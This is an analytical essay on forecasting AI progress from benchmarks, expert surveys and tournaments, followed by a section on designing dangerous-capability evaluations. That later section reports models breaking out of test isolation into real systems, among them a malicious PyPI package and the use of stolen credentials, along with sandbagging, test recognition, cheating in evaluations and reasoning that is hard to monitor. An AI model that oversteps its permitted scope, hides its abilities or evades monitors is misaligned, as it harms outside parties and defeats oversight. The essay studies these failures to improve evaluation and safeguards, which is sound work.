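Even with those additions, researchers would have to run a new model on rated questions before they could estimate its abilities. In 2018 they might have used the method to learn why existing programs failed Winograd schemas and which other questions those programs would get wrong, but not that a model released the following year could solve 90% of the schemas.

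## What the record means for forecasting AI capabilities

People who predict AI progress from a test tend to infer either that machines that fail it now will keep failing for years, or that machines that pass it have the ability it was meant to measure. Syed made both inferences about his board game, Arimaa. He expected programs that relied on look-ahead to keep losing until at least 2020, and he wrote on the Arimaa website that once computers beat the best players, we could "rightfully wonder if they now have real intelligence". Sharp, a program that could only play Arimaa, won in 2015.

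Forecasters who expect a machine's failure on a test to last will underestimate the pace of AI progress. The eleven beaten tests had a median lifetime of two years, so a current failure is a poor guide to future performance. Forecasters can also overestimate how complete progress is by assuming that a system that passes a test has the ability the test was meant to measure. That assumption failed for the fine-tuned systems that solved Winograd schemas, and high scores on written virology tests did not carry over when novices went into a laboratory. GPT-3's success on the schemas, however, probably did reflect some knowledge of the world.

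### Predictions about single tests

Several people in this history put a date on their expectations:

| Prediction | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy: a program will beat Levy at chess within ten years | 1968 | It took 21 years |
| Hut: beating a Go champion may take a hundred years or more | 1997 | It took 19 years |
| Syed: look-ahead alone won't win at Arimaa before 2020 | 2002 | A program that combined search with learned knowledge won in 2015 |
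| Wu: programs will catch up at Arimaa in one or two decades | 2011 | His own program did it in 4 years |
| Tao, as quoted by Wolf: FrontierMath will resist AI for several years | 2024 | GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier 22 months after launch |
| Phan and colleagues: models could plausibly pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | The best scores were 53.0% with tools and 38.3% without |

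Most of these forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve. McCarthy's overestimated it, and so did Phan and colleagues' if results obtained with tools are excluded. Tao also didn't expect AI to do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years. Eighteen months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so Tao's forecast also underestimated progress on problems already posed.

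Six predictions can't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember the striking misses. Some of the six are also hard to score. Syed's prediction covered only one kind of program, and "plausibly" could mean a chance of 20% or 70%.

### Forecasting tournaments

Organised tournaments avoid some of these problems by fixing the questions and deadlines in advance and asking for probabilities. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one in 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. The two most prominent were MMLU and MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests.

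The best MATH score at the time was 7%, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found this surprisingly bold and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. In 2022 a Google model scored 50.3%, three years ahead of schedule. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt wrote that the first-year results fell in the far right tail of the forecasts and that the experts he had talked to also underestimated progress.

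A contestant who commented on *AI forecasting one year in* partly blamed Hypermind's interface, which limited how uncertain a forecast could be. The contestant thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but was 90% sure the MATH result would still have been a surprise. Another commenter noted that the only MATH scores available in 2021 came from models that answered without reasoning step by step. The forecasters extrapolated from those scores just before researchers found that step-by-step reasoning worked better.

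They were too optimistic about only one of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was broader. It brought together 169 domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of these now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

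| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the outcomes were not independent. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000, is therefore misleading. It is fairer to say that the forecasters made one large mistake about language models, which affected all four forecasts.

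The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

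Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, but predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH.

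### The 2025 survey

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several benchmarks rise quickly, and some of them had adjusted. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the following year, and 421 replied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
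|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
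| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half predicted the year's developments about as accurately as the other half, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term view is right. Similarly, the 2022 tournament showed no clear link between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

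Forecasters erred for different reasons on different benchmarks. On Cybench, some misjudged companies' behaviour, expecting them to avoid publishing high scores because a strong result would invite scrutiny of the model's hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned that scores rise fastest in the middle of the range and would soon approach the top, but progress slowed before then.

Forecasters predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly, but the score may have understated the models' ability. So many of the problems were faulty that a score of 40.7% may mean models had solved about 70% of the sound ones.

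The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to High. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI counts this as a case where forecasters underestimated AI capabilities. But OpenAI first applied the rating as a precaution, so forecasters may have misjudged how cautious the company would be as much as what its models could do.

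### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers since 2025. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered questions for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), including one about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's system solved one in 88 hours around October 2026.

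An early success is compatible with a forecast of 60% by the end of 2040, but unlikely under it. If the chance per year were constant, the forecast would imply about a 6% chance in the first thirteen months. The experts may well have put that early chance lower, if they expected AI to improve over the period.

In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the best earlier models had solved one each. The 14% forecast amounts to about two problems, and on a test that small, luck can account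 for a good part of the miss.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth wave of a Forecasting Research Institute survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert expected the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

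The panel has raised its expectations slowly. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047. The question defined it as a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave, which covers deaths, life expectancy and wealth. Nobody will be able to score those forecasts for years.

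Forecasters have therefore mostly underestimated how quickly AI scores would rise on tests with definite answers. They expected faster change than occurred in some other areas, such as climate technology, resistance to attack and public concern. But they did not overestimate every effect on the world, and their revenue forecast was too low by nearly half.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

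A forecast tied to one test inherits that test's flaws. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to estimate a single general ability for each model. Its basic equation resembles the one that Zhou and colleagues used, except that it infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, not from a description of the questions:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores at once. Setting C to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 fixes the scale.

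On a benchmark with difficulty D = 150 and slope α = 0.2, a model with capability 140 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 50%, and one at 160 scores 88%.

The method can compare models that have no useful test in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%. If α is 0.2, B is 10 points ahead on the method's scale. On a harder benchmark, where A scores near zero, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is 10 points ahead of B and 20 ahead of A. As old tests saturate, new ones can extend the scale, as long as some models score in the middle range on both.

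Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the record-setting models of two periods. The index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024. On the imaginary benchmark above, going from 12% to 88% requires a 20-point rise in the index, which takes 40 months at the old rate and 17 at the new one. The faster rate would be enough to explain much of the apparent shortening of test lifetimes if the tests were equally difficult relative to the models of their day.

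The change of pace is also the method's main weakness. Extending the old line to June 2026 would have predicted a record of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162. On the same benchmark, a model at 144 would get 23% and a model at 162 would get 92%. The current line reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model, but this range assumes that the trend continues.

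The difficulty of a new test is also hard to estimate while every model scores near zero. If the best model scores 1% and α is 0.2, the test's difficulty is 23 points above the model's capability, and a score of 50% is about 20 months of progress away. If α is 0.1, the gap is 46 points, or more than three years. A designer who has only low scores can't tell which value is right, so the index gives little guidance about a test like ARC-AGI-3 at launch.

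A single score also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are half a point apart on the index, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of that gap.

Steady trends can still be useful. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, measures how well language models predict real events using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended that trend and projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 models had probably caught up, according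 to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### Using past lifetimes as a base rate

A forecaster can also ignore the content of a new test and estimate how long it will last from how long similar tests lasted. This guards against relying too much on the designer's favored theory of what is hard for machines, but the estimate depends heavily on which tests count as similar. A new test has an 86% chance of lasting more than 15 months based on tests published before 2020, but only a 40% chance based on those from the first seven months of 2025.

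The recent group is more relevant but very small. A reasonable forecast for a new test with short, checkable answers would start near the lower figure, then move up if models have no success and down if they already solve a few questions. It should also leave a substantial chance of a sudden jump, since Steinhardt's forecasters and the old ECI trend both failed to predict one. Base rates are less useful for work that can't be graded automatically, because hardly any of the beaten tests involved such work.

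### Will progress on checkable tasks carry over?

How well the benchmark record predicts the next few years depends largely on whether AI success spreads from tasks with a clear right answer to tasks without one. Two essays published three days apart in November 2026 reached very different conclusions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Part of their evidence comes from a new kind of test called a shadow evaluation, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper, so the agents couldn't look up the answer, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each of two papers. They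 did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* provides direct evidence about a task that ordinary benchmarks avoid, and its main argument is that benchmarks have this limitation. But two papers are a small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. The results also show a gap at only one point in time. Researchers would have to repeat the test with new models to show that the gap is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to do so.

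Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. By November 13, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school contest problems, and two years later they had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

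The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He also thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians settle conjectures as a means to understanding their subject. AI companies mainly want to know which training methods work, so an agent that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could be enormously valuable to them.

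That is a good reply to Ord, but it doesn't fully answer the shadow evaluations, which tested agents on AI research itself and in which the agents' persistence and engineering weren't enough. Experiments are also slower to check than proofs. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, but testing a new training method may require an expensive run, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

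Evidence from inside the companies also supports Patel's view. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These findings are compatible with the failed shadow evaluations if people still choose the questions and AI does much of the work that follows.

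Both positions could repeat the test designers' mistakes. The claim that machines can't do open-ended research is a theory about what is difficult for them, and a forecaster who expects it to hold for a decade is relying on the first inference. Patel relies on the second by treating success in mathematics as a sign of what AI can do in a different field. The record supports Patel better on speed, but Kapoor and colleagues have better evidence of what the tested agents could do.

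The essays also differ about what happens after a capability exists. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change more slowly than models, and so will determine how quickly AI changes things. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that models are less useful at work because they learn poorly on the job, and calls it "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The doubling of the revenue forecast shows that adoption can be faster than expected, although companies can spend heavily on AI before it changes how they work.

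Informed people still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Some of their predictions will soon be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

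## How to design dangerous-capability evaluations that stay informative

Unlike Arimaa, a dangerous-capability evaluation doesn't need to stay hard for years. It can be useful even if models master it within months, provided it shows that a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability while the developer still has time to strengthen its safeguards.

If a dangerous-capability test is much easier than causing the harm, harmless models pass it too, so it can't rule out that they are dangerous. The WMDP biology questions had this problem from the start. A test that is harder than causing the harm can be falsely reassuring, because a dangerous model can fail it.

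Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the second error can happen. It never finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. But Anthropic later found that an early version of the model had broken into real outside systems in January 2026, during a test that was accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three similar incidents in which models got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Some real systems are easier to break into than AISI's simulated network, so a model that can't complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack may still do damage.

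### How much warning a score gives

Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, and OpenAI had promised to strengthen its safeguards once a model scored 20%. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The promise would not have taken effect until Astra, which was already far past the threshold. A company that also tracked its competitors' scores would have had at least a month's notice, because Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July.

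To see how low the alarm would have to be, it helps to convert each score p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 1% to 2% counts as about as much progress as going from 50% to 67%. Sol's score becomes −2.47 and Astra's 0.52, an increase of 3.0.

Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50%, where the log-odds are 0. An alarm set at 20% is 1.4 lower in log-odds. If each new model improves by 3.0 from a random starting point, the chance that one scores between the alarm and the threshold is a little under half. Setting the alarm at 5%, which is 2.9 below the threshold, raises the chance to 98%, and that alarm would have gone off for Sol. But if each model improved by only 0.5, about six would score between that alarm and the threshold, and the developer would have to apply extra safeguards to all of them.

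No alarm setting would have worked for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, because Sol never solved it and both Astra models always did. A dozen runs also can't reliably detect a small chance of success. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, testers need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, 59 attempts would cost about $10,000, which seems cheap for a range that took five months to build.

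### Getting earlier notice

All-or-nothing scoring makes progress look more sudden than it is. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack 90% of the time, it will finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. A tester who records only finished attacks will miss much of the earlier improvement.

Testers can give partial credit for milestones. On The Last Ones, AISI counted the steps each model completed. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 out of 32, a clear sign that a stronger model might finish. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, averaged 22. Milestones are harder to define for Zero Energy because AISI planted no route, so it couldn't list the steps in advance. Testers could still record general achievements, such as the first stolen password or the first machine under the model's control.

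Testing during training would also help, because it adds measurements between model releases. Mythos Preview improved on both of AISI's earlier ranges from one version to another. Outside tests can currently come very late. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17.

An article listed on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page calls for outside assessments of training runs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a step in that direction. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company plans a release. The main drawback is the labour, since each version of a model needs its own serious attempt to get its best performance. A partly trained model may also do badly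 only because it doesn't yet follow instructions well.

A developer can also act on a forecast, before any model reaches the alarm. Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 40 hours, the best model is at 10 hours, and new safeguards take a year to build. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 8 months. At that rate, the two doublings from 10 to 40 hours would take 16 months, so the developer could wait four months before starting. Three months later AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, which would leave just over nine months, too little time to build the safeguards.

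Even the shorter estimate was too cautious. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models exceeded AISI's projections. Forecasting is still better than waiting for a test to saturate, but the developer should plan for the fast end of the range and add a safety margin.

### What each design fixes

Designers have proposed several other ways to keep these tests useful:

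| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales with no top, such as time horizons | A fixed ceiling | Experts must attempt very long tasks | METR's estimates became unreliable above 16 hours |
| Generated or refreshed tasks | Contamination | Constant work on new tasks | Astra scored 100% on old software flaws and 39% on new ones |
| A reserve of harder tasks | Saturation | Months of building | Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it |
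| Trials with human participants | Written tests that don't reflect practical help | Many people and many months | The 2025 laboratory trial was too small for a clear answer |
| Several harnesses and strong elicitation | Underestimated ability | Computing and staff time | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same games |
| Expiry dates | Outdated reassurance | Repeated testing | A later version of Mythos Preview solved a range the earlier one couldn't |
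| Commitments about saturation | Excuses after the fact | Safeguards that may prove unnecessary | Little direct evidence |

Refreshing the tasks doesn't ensure early warning. On OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, which uses recent software flaws, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%, so an alarm set at 20% would again have gone off only once the score had reached 39.0%. Refreshed tests are most useful for checking whether an old score came from memorized answers.

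A reserve of harder tasks works only if the designer can judge what is hard for a model. Irregular sorts its FrontierCyber challenges, which use real software and hardware, into four levels. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, so the labels were a poor guide to what Sol would find difficult. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, which leaves room for later models to improve, but after Zero Energy it would be unwise to assume that a model scoring zero is far from succeeding.

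Larger human trials could give clearer answers, but roughly halving the uncertainty of the 2025 laboratory trial would take about 600 people, four times as many as it had. If the estimate stayed the same, the larger trial would suggest that models multiply novices' chance of success by somewhere between about 1.0 and 1.9, which would barely exclude no effect. Organisers could save time by recruiting participants and preparing the laboratory before a new model is ready.

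Of these measures, strong elicitation probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because it can make an existing test more informative without new tasks. AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changed both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledged that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, tokens or different prompts. Testers also have to read the transcripts, since AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

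An expiry date on a test result would make a developer repeat the test after a fixed period, or sooner if the model or its harness changes. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. For a dangerous capability, I think the developer should also commit to treating models as having the capability if they saturate a test before a harder one is ready. This would give the developer a reason to build the next test in time, but also a reason to elicit less effort from the model, so outsiders should run the test or at least check it.

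### Models that hide abilities or recognise tests

All these designs assume that a model is trying to succeed. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*, and AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting it. A tester can look for unexplained drops between versions of a model, or compare its test results with its everyday work. Neither check is conclusive, because a model can also do badly for other reasons.

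A model that recognises a test might also behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Evaluators can look for such suspicions by reading a model's reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, although Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

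### When a realistic test reaches real systems

More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but they can be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents:

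- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further in.
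- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the target was real.

The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, which also covered the Opus 4.6 incident, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

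To test this, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models always said first, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

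Anthropic's earlier pre-release tests had given no indication of behaviour this severe. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and published new rules in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should cut off the internet by default, check the isolation before every evaluation and make sure the task can be solved. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming it has no access. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. Monitors shouldn't rely only on the model's own account, because one type of monitor Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 transcript accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

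Isolation makes a test less realistic. An attacker's model could look up new flaws and download tools, so a test without internet access may understate the danger. Anthropic allows exceptions if testers can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted area. That seems sensible, but AISI had an incident of its own with Mythos 5 after deliberately giving the model internet access.

Newer models may be more careful, though the evidence conflicts. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests used different situations, so both results may be right, but a developer who ran only the first would have had too favourable a picture of Astra.

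### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't check elicitation, unfinished models or internal incidents without access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR employees to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on more limited terms.

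OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Before the detailed terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff and has only the authority over Anthropic that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

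Gyges is right that comparing METR to bank examiners is too generous, because regulators have legal powers that METR lacks. METR can tell the public that a test was weak or a safeguard inadequate, but it can't stop a release. It can still correct a real problem, because a developer's claim that a model failed a test is much more credible if outsiders have seen how hard the developer tried to make it pass. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, added that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

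### From inability to safeguards

In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Six months later it published an example of an argument that safeguards would prevent misuse. OpenAI made the same shift in August 2026, when it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security because it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

If tests can't rule out that a model could cause a harm, the developer should assume that it could. The model is safe to release only if the developer can show that people won't get dangerous help from it and that it won't cause the harm on its own. Capability tests still matter because they show how strong the safeguards must be.

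One objection is that safeguards may fail too often. At the 91.5% refusal rate OpenAI reported for Astra, an attacker who made ten independent attempts to get forbidden cyber help would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. But these measures have to stop most of the attackers who get past the model's refusals, and only testing by skilled opponents can show whether they do.

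Safeguards on a public product also don't protect against every use of the model. Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests deliberately run without the usual cyber protections. Someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards, and so could anyone who downloads an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to run.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the latest jumps. If they did so with the same four-to-seven-month delay, an open model with Astra's abilities would appear between January and April 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards would have given defenders only a few months to fix their systems.
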